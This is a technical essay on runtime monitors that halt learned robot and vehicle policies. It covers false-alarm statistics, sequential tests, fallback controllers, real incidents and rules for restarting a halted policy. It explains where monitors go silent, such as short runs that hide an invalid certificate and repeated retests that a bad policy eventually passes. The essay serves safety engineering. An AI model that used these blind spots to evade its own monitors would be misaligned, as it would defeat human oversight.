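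Suppose a monitor's test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time it runs. At ten checks a second, it runs 36,000 times an hour, so engineers should expect 36 false alarms an hour. If the checks are independent, the monitor has only a 55% chance of completing its first minute without one. The 0.1% rate applies to a single check, but a monitor that halts the policy on the first alarm will do so if any check gives a false one.

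*Certify, Then Select* measures this effect in a simulation where a robot arm moved a can past a moving obstacle. Each safety check allowed a margin for error in the obstacle's predicted position, which was meant to be wide enough 99% of the time at any one step. Over episodes of up to 300 steps, the error exceeded the margin at least once in 56.5% of episodes with the paper's own method and in 62.5% with a conventional filter. If the errors had been independent, this would have happened in about 95% of full-length episodes, so they must have clustered.

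Engineers can fix this by calibrating on whole episodes. They score each recorded episode by its largest error, scaled to the usual error at that step, and choose a margin that covers 95% of episodes. In the same test, errors then exceeded the margin in 4.5% and 5.5% of episodes, close to the intended 5%. The new margins were only 1.30 times as wide as the old ones, but the share of episodes in which the arm delivered the can without breaking a constraint fell from 70% to 64% with the paper's method and from 47% to 38% with the filter. The arm never touched the obstacle with either kind of margin, so the stronger guarantee did not reduce collisions in this test.

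A second test, in which a pedestrian crossed a simulated robot's path, did show a difference. When the robot used braking as its fallback, 48 contacts under the per-step margins happened during steps the safety check was supposed to cover. Under the episode margins, no contacts happened during those steps, and the 50 remaining contacts all came after the robot had stopped.

### Calibrating on the wrong steps

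A threshold can also fail because the calibration data leave out the moments that matter. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, studied simulated cruise control with a predictor that assumes the car ahead keeps its speed. They set an error threshold from 500 single steps under normal conditions. The threshold covered 97% of errors on new steps of ordinary cruising, above their 90% target. But in every one of 120 complete 50-second episodes, at least one error exceeded it.

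The car ahead brakes at some point in every episode. When it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, its speed changes by 0.4 metres per second in one 0.1-second step, well above the threshold of about 0.09. Doubling the calibration sample to 1,000 steps made no difference, because neither the original steps nor the extra ones included braking. When Zhou and colleagues calibrated on the largest error in each episode instead, the threshold rose to about 0.4. A predictor that also accounted for braking and acceleration would have cut the largest error to 0.0035, a far better remedy than making the margin four times as wide.

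Widening the margin after episode-level calibration changes how the car drives, so new episodes no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Strictly, engineers would have to recalibrate after every change. The effect was small in these simulations, where the episode thresholds covered 165 of 180 episodes before the change and 164 after it. *Certify, Then Select* avoids the problem by assuming that the obstacle moves the same way whatever the robot does, which is false if a person steps aside for the robot.

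### CUSUM, step by step

Instead of judging each reading separately, a monitor can add up evidence. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, needs only one running total. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, describes a version for SafeContract, a tool that monitors a robot policy through its actions alone. At each step, the monitor does the following:

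1. It computes the share of calibration scores that are at least as unusual as the current one. This share is the p-value, p.
2. If p is below a chosen level α, such as 5%, it adds 1 to the total.
3. It subtracts α, whatever the value of p.
4. If the total is now negative, it resets it to zero.
5. If the total exceeds a threshold h, it raises an alarm.

The formula is Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 1[pₜ < α] − α), where 1[pₜ < α] is 1 if pₜ < α and 0 otherwise.

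With α at 5%, an unusual step raises the total by 0.95 and an ordinary step lowers it by 0.05, so 19 ordinary steps cancel one unusual step. If a fault makes 20% of steps look unusual, the total climbs by 0.15 per step on average and reaches a threshold of 10 after about 67 steps, or seven seconds at ten checks a second. The reset to zero keeps the total from going negative during a long quiet spell, which would delay the alarm for a later fault.

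In familiar conditions, 5% of steps look unusual by design, so the total stays level on average, but random variation eventually carries it past any threshold h. With h at 10 and independent steps, this happens about once every four minutes. Subtracting 0.10 per step instead of 0.05 makes the total drift downwards in familiar conditions, and each one-point increase in h then makes the average time between false alarms roughly four times as long. Raising h therefore makes false alarms rarer, but it can't rule them out over a long enough period. Gupta reports no test results for this detector.

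### Betting against the certificate

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the monitor checks. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets at every step that the safety certificate is wrong. The bets never take the gambler's money, M, below zero, and M can't grow on average while the certificate is valid. If the certificate stays valid, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

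To prove this, let α be 5%, so that 1/α is 20, and suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If this happens with probability p, the gambler's average holding is at least 20 × p. That average can't be more than the starting 1 unit, so p is at most 5%.

Cao and colleagues apply this to their condition that a certificate's value, B, must not rise on average. After each step, the monitor multiplies M by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is the stake. The monitor sets the stake before measuring δ. If δ averages zero or less, the factor averages at most 1. The stake never exceeds 1/B, so M can't become negative even if B drops to zero.

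The simplest stake is always 1/B, which makes M equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. A run that starts with B at 0.02 then sets off the alarm when B reaches 0.4, but a run that starts at 0.2 would have to reach 4, and the system may already be outside the safe set when B is 1. Cao and colleagues therefore adapt the stake to recent changes in B. Their monitor bets nothing while B has mostly been falling and bets more once B rises steadily. If B falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and then climbs to 0.40, the simple stake ends with M at 4, while an adaptive stake that lost nothing during the fall could reach almost 8.

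A monitor can also use this method to test whether a policy fails in at most 0.1% of runs. It multiplies M by 5 after each failure and by about 0.996 after each clean run, so the average multiplier is 1 when the failure rate is exactly 0.1%. At the start of operation, M would pass 20 after two failures within about 55 clean runs, or three within about 450.

The warehouse contract bars a policy with no record, while the betting test lets it run until its record shows a failure rate above 0.1%. The contract's stricter rule makes sense for granting permission, but the betting test may be better for withdrawing it later, because a single unlucky failure is less likely to halt a good policy.

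### Alarm rates under valid and invalid certificates

Cao and colleagues tested their monitor on simulated systems whose certificates they knew to be valid or invalid. The certificates were valid for a simple one-dimensional system and an oscillator, both with random disturbances. Adding a further disturbance from step 100 onwards made the oscillator's certificate invalid. For a second oscillator, the researchers trained a policy and a certificate from samples, then proved that the certificate fails at a particular state. Each test used 1,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each, and α set to 5%.

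The threshold can also change during a run. At step t of K it is a^(K−t)/α, and the designer chooses a. If a is 1, the threshold stays at 1/α, which is 20 here. A patient monitor (a above 1) needs more evidence to fire early in the run, to avoid alarms over brief fluctuations, and an impatient one (a below 1) needs less. The table gives the results for the adaptive stake. Its last two columns show the share of starting states from which the alarm rate exceeded the guaranteed limit.

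| Threshold | Start → end | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Highest alarm rate from any start, valid certificates | Above limit, disturbed oscillator | Above limit, trained certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | about 1,090 → 20 | 5% | 0.1% | 79.9% | 78.4% |
| Constant | 20 → 20 | 5% | 0.9% | 82.1% | 79.0% |
| Impatient | about 7.4 → 20 | 13.6% | 3.5% | 82.6% | 80.6% |

With the simple stake and a constant threshold, the last two figures were only 18.1% and 24.0%, so the adaptive stake accounts for most of the detection. Patience hardly reduced detection by the end of a run, but it delayed the alarms. Cao and colleagues also prove that no preset schedule can keep the 5% limit in every case if its threshold ever drops below 20. Earlier alarms therefore require better bets or a weaker guarantee.

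### Stopping a robot arm in time

The delay mattered in the test with the robot arm and its six faults, where the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. Cao and colleagues repeated those runs with a protective stop, which sets the motion command to zero and locks the joints as soon as the monitor raises an alarm. The arm then left the workspace in 19 runs with the impatient threshold, 40 with the constant one, and 65 with the patient one.

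This test used an α of 10%, but the impatient threshold raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms to about 27%. None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered an alarm, but with so few runs, this is only weak support for that limit.

The guarantee covers alarms under a valid certificate, but not alarms in runs that would have stayed safe anyway. Of the 137 alarms, at least 54 stopped an arm that would have stayed inside the workspace. Under the mildest fault, a constant push of 10 newtons, the arm never left the workspace in 30 runs. The monitor still stopped 15 of those runs, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10.

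Many of the 19 remaining exits happened too fast for the test. Under some of the strongest faults, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. A test that accumulates evidence therefore can't replace the safety margin, which has to trigger a halt on a single reading. Such a test suits checks that can take longer, such as whether the certificate still describes the machine.

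### What silence from the monitor leaves open

A silent monitor doesn't prove that the system is safe, because a system can move towards an unsafe state while B behaves as the certificate allows.

Even a valid certificate allows some failures. It guarantees only that a run starting where the certificate's value is B leaves the safe set with probability at most B. In the one-dimensional system, B is the square of the position, so a run that starts at 0.4 has at most a 16% chance of leaving.

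The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the certificate is valid either. The trained certificate for the second oscillator was wrong from the first step, but the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold. When Cao and colleagues ended the runs after 100 steps, the monitor raised no alarms. A machine that makes short trips and restarts the test each time could use an invalid certificate indefinitely.

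### Which signals predict failure

All these methods depend on a signal that changes when something goes wrong. Gupta compared several such signals in 450 simulated episodes with three robot policies. VQ-BeT builds movements from a learned set of discrete codes, and Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a movement. Each pushed a block to a target in 200 episodes. ACT, which predicts short sequences of movements, handed a cube from one robot arm to another in 50 episodes.

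Gupta scored each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a higher value than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The scores come from 100 episodes for each of the first two policies and 50 for ACT.

| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
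| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Velocity violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The reversal rate predicted failure well for all three policies because policies that were about to fail often moved back and forth without making progress. Velocity checks predicted little, although Gupta calls them the most common safety mechanism in the deployment code for such policies. For Diffusion Policy, episodes with more velocity violations were slightly more likely to succeed, since successful runs contained larger and more confident movements.

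This isn't a reason to drop speed limits, because "failure" here means an unfinished task, and a robot that finishes its task at high speed can still injure someone. The signals also summarise whole episodes, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a monitor could have raised the alarm in time. For example, a policy may have started reversing only after it was already stuck.

SafeContract clips each action to preset limits on position and speed and logs the violation, but it doesn't halt the policy. To use reversals in a halting contract, engineers would have to choose a time window and a threshold and measure how early the alarm fires.

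### When most alarms are false

Suppose one episode in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 95% of dangerous episodes but raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 are dangerous and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are true, or about 9%.

In Gupta's tests, roughly 40% of episodes failed. At that rate, more than 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. A monitor can therefore perform very well on a test set full of failures even if about ten in eleven of its alarms are false in service. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095% for half its alarms to be true.

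A monitor can still be useful when most of its alarms are false. If no alarm fires, the chance that an episode is dangerous falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. Whether that is worth eleven halts for every real danger depends on how disruptive each halt is.

### Limiting false alarms or missed dangers

Cao and colleagues guarantee a limit on false alarms but not on missed dangers. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, limit missed dangers instead. A person watches the policy run, often in simulation, and stops it when its behaviour becomes unsafe. The method stores the state at which each unsafe run ended. In operation, it raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a distance r of a stored state. The method sets r from the distances among the stored states so that, on average, at most a share ε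 of future unsafe runs go without an alarm.

A guarantee on false alarms or on misses means little without the other rate, because a monitor can meet any limit on false alarms by never raising an alarm and any limit on misses by always raising one. Feldman and colleagues point out that the choice of distance measure affects how many false alarms their method raises, but the guarantee holds even for a poor choice. A contract that guarantees one rate should therefore at least report a measured value for the other.

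The two guarantees also need different data. Engineers can calibrate false alarms on safe runs, which are plentiful, or use a betting test that needs no calibration runs, but they need recorded failures to calibrate misses. With 25 recorded failures, a ranking method like this one can't guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 26, or 3.8%, unless it raises an alarm everywhere. If one run in 1,000 fails, collecting 25 failures takes about 25,000 runs, which is a strong reason to collect them in simulation. The guarantee also assumes that future failures resemble the recorded ones, so the alarm could miss a failure in fog that is far from every stored state.

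An alarm can count as a success under this guarantee even if it comes at the moment of failure, too late for a fallback to help. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the person stop runs early, or that engineers label a state several steps before the failure instead. A warehouse vehicle that needs 1.3 seconds to stop would need labels at least 1.3 seconds before the failure.

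## What takes over when a policy is disabled, and when may the policy return?

An alarm protects a machine only if the fallback that takes over can still bring the machine to safety. The choice of fallback matters as much as the timing, because a manoeuvre that is safe in one situation can injure someone in another. Once the machine is safe, people have to decide whether the halted policy should control it again.

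### The switching condition

A monitor takes time to detect that a condition has failed, and the machine takes more time to transfer control. The policy keeps acting during both delays. Let x be the state when the condition fails, t₁ the detection delay and t₂ the transfer delay. A halt is certain to come in time only if

Reach(x, t₁ + t₂) ⊆ R,

where Reach is the set of all states the policy could bring about within that time, and R is the fallback's recoverable set.

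Suppose the car that can brake at 1 metre per second squared is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second. Full braking would stop it with a metre to spare, but the brakes take hold half a second after the monitor raises the alarm. If the policy holds its speed during that delay, the car has 2 metres left and needs exactly 2 metres to stop. If the policy accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the car is 1.875 metres from the wall and moving at 2.5 metres per second when braking starts, and it hits the wall at about 1.6 metres per second. The alarm was correct in both cases but came too late in the second. To allow for the acceleration, the monitor would have to raise the alarm 4.25 metres from the wall.

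*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) bases a robot's safety guarantee on a condition of this kind. The guarantee holds as long as a certified switch to the recovery mode is still possible, so engineers need an accurate model only of that mode. They still have to limit what the policy can do during the delay, as in the car example.

The time between readings adds to the detection delay. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) ranks states by safety level, with "bad" as the worst. The machine can't have passed through a bad state unobserved if the monitor samples often enough that the machine can't skip a level between readings, and if no two consecutive readings are unsafe. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) converts a certificate about positions into a time limit at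 the design stage. During operation, a scheduler only has to track how long the current command remains valid, allow for the time needed to compute a new one, and call the fallback if none arrives.

Another approach is to keep a tested escape route in memory. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes the procedure for a system without random disturbances:

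1. At each step, the monitor simulates the commands that the main controller plans to give next.
2. If they lead to a region where the backup controller is known to work, the monitor stores them.
3. If they don't, it declares a fault, plays back the last stored sequence, and leaves the backup in control permanently.

The stored sequence still works because the monitor checked it before the fault appeared. The handover is a halt in the strict sense because the procedure includes no way for the main controller to return.

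All these methods depend on R, and engineers can overestimate it. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) simulates a spacecraft with a limit on its rotation speed. Under unknown disturbances, a standard filter based on a backup controller let the spacecraft exceed the limit several times, while a version that accounted for disturbances kept it within the limit.

### When removing power is a safe stop

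Cutting the power is the simplest fallback. It suits a stationary robot arm whose brakes lock when the current stops, because the arm stays where it is. But a drone without power falls, and an airliner needs working flight controls until it lands.

A fast-moving arm may also need power to brake. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 therefore distinguishes three kinds of stop. The first cuts power immediately, the second brakes the machine under power and then cuts it, and the third leaves power on after the machine has stopped. Even for a stationary arm, the right choice depends on what the arm is doing. Locking the brakes is wrong if the arm has pinned someone against a table, and cutting power may make a gripper drop its load if it needs power to stay closed.

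### Cruise, 2023: the vehicle moved after the impact

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise explained the second movement in its recall report to the US road-safety regulator that November. The collision-detection software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it made the car pull out of traffic when the car should have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 cars and changed how the software responds after a collision.

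Pulling over is a sensible fallback for a car that has lost a sensor in a traffic lane, but it is safe only if the space in front of the car and underneath it is clear. After this impact, it wasn't. Staying put would have been safer, but the car pulled over because of a faulty classification. A contract with more than one fallback therefore needs a rule for choosing among them and a default for when the evidence is doubtful. After a collision, a sensible default is to stay put until a person has checked.

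### Air France 447: the crew as the fallback

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when its airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the two co-pilots in the cockpit had to fly by hand. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection. All 228 people on board died.

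The autopilot was right to disconnect because the readings were unreliable. The aircraft was intact and in level flight at the handover, so physically the switching condition held. But the BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and the captain, who had been resting, did not return to the cockpit until about a minute and a half after the disconnection.

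When a person is the fallback, the transfer delay includes the time they need to understand the situation, so the recoverable set depends on training and instruments as well as physics. The instruments were misleading at a critical point in this accident. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers rejected the data it depended on. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could bring the warning back.

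An automatic fallback would avoid the delay, but John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks automatic switching is impossible to certify for damaged aircraft. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, he considers a design that switches from a classical controller to an adaptive one after damage. He thinks it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about the damage, since a control surface may have come off cleanly or may still be flapping. Without such assumptions, nobody can compute R. The F-16's ground-collision system switches automatically and works in service, but it flies a known manoeuvre and doesn't have to cope with arbitrary damage.

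### Several fallbacks instead of one

With only one fallback, the monitor may have to halt the policy early, because the policy is allowed to go only where that fallback can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses several fallbacks. Its example is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path on a sidewalk, and the fallbacks are versions of a simple path-following controller with different settings, such as speed.

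Before deployment, the method computes the positions and headings from which each fallback can recover, and the longest time a recovery can take. It does this separately for different ranges of path curvature, because a state that is recoverable on a left-hand bend may not be recoverable on a right-hand one. During operation, the monitor works as follows:

1. It predicts the state that the policy's next action would produce.
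2. For each fallback, it estimates which curvatures the robot could meet during the recovery and keeps only the states that are recoverable under all of them.
3. If at least one fallback can recover from the predicted state, it allows the action and remembers the fastest such fallback.
4. If none can, it blocks the action and gives control to the fallback it remembered at the previous step.

The last step is safe if the monitor's prediction was accurate, because the monitor has already established that this fallback can recover from the robot's present state. When the simulation used the same equations as the proof, predicting one step ahead was enough. Jäger and colleagues needed a more realistic simulator to find out how far ahead the real robot's monitor must predict. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case. The worst case is what counts towards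 the delay, and it used less than a tenth of the time between commands.

### The policy library and its completeness theorem

*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates a library of fallbacks at every step. Designers supply some of these manoeuvres, such as stopping, reversing or turning, and the robot can generate others as it discovers its surroundings. The method discards every fallback whose simulated path breaks a constraint within a fixed time. It then selects the remaining fallback that leaves the widest range of safe commands, and changes the policy's command as little as possible to keep it within that range.

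A completeness theorem states when the library is sure to contain a safe fallback. Suppose that some controller, which need not be in the library, would keep the safety measure h at γ or more for the next T seconds. Suppose also that for every possible controller, some fallback in the library follows a path that stays within a distance δ of that controller's path. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance, the fallback closest to the safe controller keeps h at

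γ − L × δ

or more. This is positive if δ is less than γ/L. If h is the distance to an obstacle in metres, L is 1, and an escape with half a metre of clearance guarantees a safe fallback in the library if δ is below half a metre.

That condition is hard to meet. In the hospital test described below, a robot that can move at 2.85 metres per second plans 7.2 seconds ahead, so it could end up anywhere within about 20 metres. The library includes 12 directions spread over a half-circle, and neighbouring directions are several metres apart at that distance. During operation, the method checks each fallback directly and never computes δ, so the theorem shows why a richer library helps but doesn't certify a particular one.

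The hospital test used 100 simulated cases in which stopping was unsafe. Stretchers that filled the usable width of a corridor approached at 3 metres per second, faster than the robot could retreat, so it had to wait in a side room until they passed. The method succeeded in 86 cases, while the best method with a single fallback succeeded in 14. That fallback retraced the robot's route, a poor choice against faster stretchers. A variant with the same library of fallbacks is a more informative comparison. It selected whichever fallback changed the policy's command least and succeeded in one case, so having more fallbacks was not enough without a good rule for choosing among them.

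The theorem covers only the planned 7.2 seconds. The stretcher gains 0.15 metres per second on a robot retreating ahead of it at full speed, or about 1.1 metres over that period. If the robot starts 2 metres ahead, its retreat passes the check, but the stretcher reaches it after about 13 seconds. Guaranteeing safety beyond the planned period requires fallbacks that end in a state the machine can hold indefinitely. Kim and colleagues prove this guarantee for fixed surroundings and fixed dynamics, under further conditions on the fallbacks. If no fallback passes the check, the method applies the one with the largest margin, without guaranteeing safety.

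The method corrects a policy's commands but doesn't halt the policy. Kim and colleagues include the policy in the library to avoid unnecessary corrections. A halting contract would have to leave the policy out of the library, or the monitor could select the halted policy as the fallback.

### Cooperation between the learned and safe channels

Classical Simplex designs keep the safe channel independent of the learned one. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two exchange information to reduce unnecessary stops. When a learned driving system proposes an unsafe action, the safe channel sends back the constraint the action would break, such as the position of an obstacle the learned system missed, and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise the safe channel brakes. The resulting action is always safe as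 long as the check never approves an unsafe one and braking is still possible. Designers have to include the time spent waiting for the second plan in the switching condition.

The safe channel can also use information from the learned system. It detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a geometric method whose detection range engineers can prove, but it can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the earlier design braked for every obstacle in view. Bansal and colleagues gave the safe channel access to the learned system's lane detection, so it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

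They permit this only for learned functions that neither feed into the learned obstacle detector nor depend on it. This rules out an earlier processing stage that feeds the detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both channels. The proof shows that if only the obstacle detector fails, the safe channel still prevents the fault from reaching the car's controls.

Their model also shows that the cooperative safe channel protects less well than an independent one when lane and obstacle detection fail together. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each link to the next component, the chance that the car acts on a fault is 75% with no safe channel, 62.5% with the cooperative one and 50% with an independent one. Neither design's guarantee covers such double faults. They may not be rare, because one network in the test system computes both lanes and obstacles from the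 same camera and laser data. The analysis also assumes that obstacles don't move towards the car and that the sensors work.

This arrangement poses another problem for a halting contract. If the coverage or alignment condition fails, the whole network becomes suspect, including its lane detection. The fallback must then be able to work without that lane detection, even if that means braking for obstacles in other lanes.

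### Recovery deadlines

A monitor can also halt a policy too soon. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a learned spacecraft controller that adapts to faults in its actuators, the devices that turn the craft. In simulation, it recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of those that changed its strength, provided the faults were within its training range. A conventional controller that did not account for the faults recovered from none.

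An adaptive controller needs time to identify a fault, and the spacecraft may behave badly until it has. During that time, a latched shield can put the spacecraft into a safe hold, which cuts the controller off before it has adapted. Shojaei therefore adds a recovery deadline, set by split conformal calibration, and makes the shield account for the adaptation before intervening. This kept the controller 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught cases that did not recover.

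The same calibration method can set a deadline for other machines from their recorded recovery times. The deadline limits how often the monitor cuts off a controller that would have succeeded, but waiting is safe only if the machine will still be in R after the deadline and the transfer delay have passed. A slowly turning spacecraft may have minutes, while a car heading for a wall may have no time to wait. If the calibrated deadline conflicts with this switching condition, the switching condition must take priority.

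The calibration also covers only faults like those recorded. A retrained version of Shojaei's controller scored between 57% and 67% on faults outside the training range, and training it on four times as much data from within that range made it worse.

*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designs fallback controllers that must recover within a set time. For a model of an inverted pendulum, its method produced usable controllers for deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds. With a deadline of 1 second, the controllers could recover from so few states that they were useless. A shorter deadline therefore shrinks R, so the monitor must act earlier.

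*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) sets a deadline for the learned policy even when there is no immediate danger. A certificate value V measures the remaining progress to the goal, and ν is the progress the monitor requires per step. The policy must reach its goal or hand over control within about 1 + V/ν steps. For example, if V is 10 and ν is 0.5, the deadline is about 21 steps.

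### Handing control back automatically

If the danger was temporary, control can return to the policy without human involvement. In the design by Jäger and colleagues, the fallback keeps control until the robot is well inside a small region around its path, where the proof guarantees stability. The return threshold is stricter than the edge of that region, which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) lets a learned drone-racing policy fly only in regions where sampling has shown it will probably succeed. Elsewhere, a model-based controller steers the drone towards the nearest such region, and the policy resumes control when the drone arrives.

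To count as recovered, a system must stay in the safe set after entering it. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) simulates controllers that start outside the safe set. An adaptive controller entered the set after 0.528 seconds, within its proven limit of 2.324 seconds, and stayed there. A simpler controller without a margin for uncertainty entered after 0.707 seconds but left again, and after 5 seconds it was further outside than at the start. A monitor that returned control at the first crossing would have counted both as successful recoveries.

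These automatic returns suit temporary switches. After a halt, people have to find out what went wrong first.

### Diagnosis and repair

The necessary work depends on which condition failed. For the warehouse contract, it might look like this:

| Failed condition | What the diagnosis must establish | What must happen before the policy returns |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical safety | whether the failures share a cause | engineers repair the policy and build a new test record |
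| Coverage | what was unfamiliar | engineers test the policy in those conditions, or keep the machine out of them |
| Safety margin | whether the surroundings, the machine or the policy caused the drop | engineers correct the cause, and the limit too if it assumed the wrong conditions |
| Policy alignment | which file changed, and why | engineers restore the approved version or verify the new one |

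Restoring approved software is the quickest route back to service, because the old evidence applies again at once. A margin failure needs the most care, because the policy may be sound if a forklift cut in front of the vehicle but probably isn't if the vehicle has repeatedly approached shelves too fast.

Recorded alarms can help repair a policy. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* tests this on a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 others. The monitor checked 1,000 runs and saved each state in which the drone violated a requirement or its certificate violated one of its own conditions. The researchers then retrained the policy and certificate together on those states.

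In 50 further runs, the drone was in a safe state 99.13% of the time, up from 93.99%. Retraining only on states where the drone was already unsafe raised the figure to 96.61%, so the certificate's warnings contributed about half the improvement. The certificate also limits how fast its value may fall, and this condition held 90.66% of the time, up from 45.38%. A monitor that also predicted violations achieved the best result for this condition, 91.67%.

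These percentages are shares of running time. In a two-minute run, the drone spent about seven seconds in an unsafe state under the original policy and still spent about one second there under the repaired policy. The repaired certificate violated a condition almost a tenth of the time, so it didn't prove safety, and the researchers give no guarantee for a repaired policy.

The 2026 robot-arm experiment by Cao and colleagues had a stronger result, with exits from the workspace falling from 83 to 1 in 180 runs. Even if those runs were a random sample of future operation, one failure in 180 would support only a failure rate below about 2.6%, while the warehouse contract requires 0.1%. The experiments show that recorded alarms are good training material, but not that a repaired policy is ready to return.

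### Fresh verification

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proposes placing the learned component outside the safety case, so that engineers can replace it without repeating the safety argument. This would make it much easier to return a policy to service. The rule makes sense where the monitor and the fallback provide the whole guarantee, as they can for the safety margin, but it can't restore the other conditions in the contract. A retrained policy has no failure record and a different hash, and it may take the machine into situations that the old policy avoided.

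A policy's safety record also can't improve while the policy is halted. After a second failure in 5,000 runs, the warehouse vehicle's policy would need about 1,300 more runs without a failure to bring its failure bound back to 0.1%. The vehicle is parked, so those runs have to come from simulation, a closed test area or supervised operation. A rule that counts only the past month's failures would be dangerous, because the count would fall to zero while the vehicle stood still.

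Repeated tests create the opposite problem, because a bad policy will eventually pass by chance. If a policy may return after 299 clean runs, one that fails in exactly 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing, the same as in the earlier example of 20 policies. If its owners may retry without limit, its chance of having passed at least once reaches 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. Each attempt takes only about 95 runs on average, because testers can stop at the first failure.

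Engineers can prevent this by dividing the permitted 5% among all future attempts. They might allow a 2.5% chance of a false pass on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and keep halving it for each later one, so the total stays below 5% for any number of attempts. The first attempt then requires about 370 clean runs, and each later attempt requires about 70 more than the one before. The same rule should apply to a series of retrained versions, since retraining may change a policy without improving it. Each attempt also needs new test scenarios, because a policy that has trained on its failures may pass the old ones by having learned those particular cases.

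### Trial without authority, then with limited authority

The policy can first run in shadow mode, proposing actions while a person or another controller drives the machine. Engineers can check the hash, how familiar the conditions are, and whether each proposed action would satisfy the certificate, but they can't observe the consequences of actions the machine doesn't take. If the policy proposes a left turn and the driver turns right, the machine never reaches the states that the left turn would have led to. Shadow mode needs an active driver because engineers would learn almost nothing if the fallback simply parked the vehicle.

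The policy therefore needs some real authority before its record can be complete. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime assurance as a limit on a learned controller's authority, and that authority lasts only while the assumptions behind it hold. Engineers can extend the authority in stages. The warehouse vehicle might first drive at 1 metre per second with a supervisor beside it, then alone in one aisle, and finally at full speed everywhere. Each stage needs its own written limits, because the full contract would bar a new version that has no record. At 40 trips per shift, one vehicle needs about 75 shifts to complete 2,995 clean runs, while ten vehicles need about eight. But clean runs at 1 metre per second are weak evidence about braking at 2 metres per second, so the final stage has to begin cautiously whatever the earlier record.

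Cruise returned in stages after its 2023 collision. In April 2024 it put human-driven cars back on the road in Phoenix, and in May it began automated driving there with safety drivers on board. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before the cars had returned to driverless service.

### Who may authorise a restart

The contract should name the people who may reset the permission value. A shift supervisor could reset it after a margin halt if the investigation finds an outside cause and the policy is unchanged. If the policy has been repaired or retrained, the value should be reset by an engineer who did not build the policy and whose pay doesn't depend on returning the machine to service. Neither the policy nor the software that retrains it should be able to write to the permission value. If several vehicles run the same software, the decision has to cover all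 of them, because any fault in the policy is in every copy.

Sometimes a public authority makes the decision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It set no end date and said it would not reinstate them until the company had met the department's requirements.

Permission to restart should also be separate from the restart itself. Under the European Union's 2006 Machinery Directive, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, but only allow someone to restart it. The person who resets the warehouse vehicle's permission value may be in an office, unable to see a child or a fallen box in front of the wheels, so someone on site should check the aisle and give a separate start command.

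## What does automatic disabling cost, and how can it fail?

Even a correct halt stops work and requires someone to investigate. The fallback also brings its own risks, as the Cruise car's attempt to pull over did. The people who write a contract have to weigh these drawbacks against the harm that a halt prevents.

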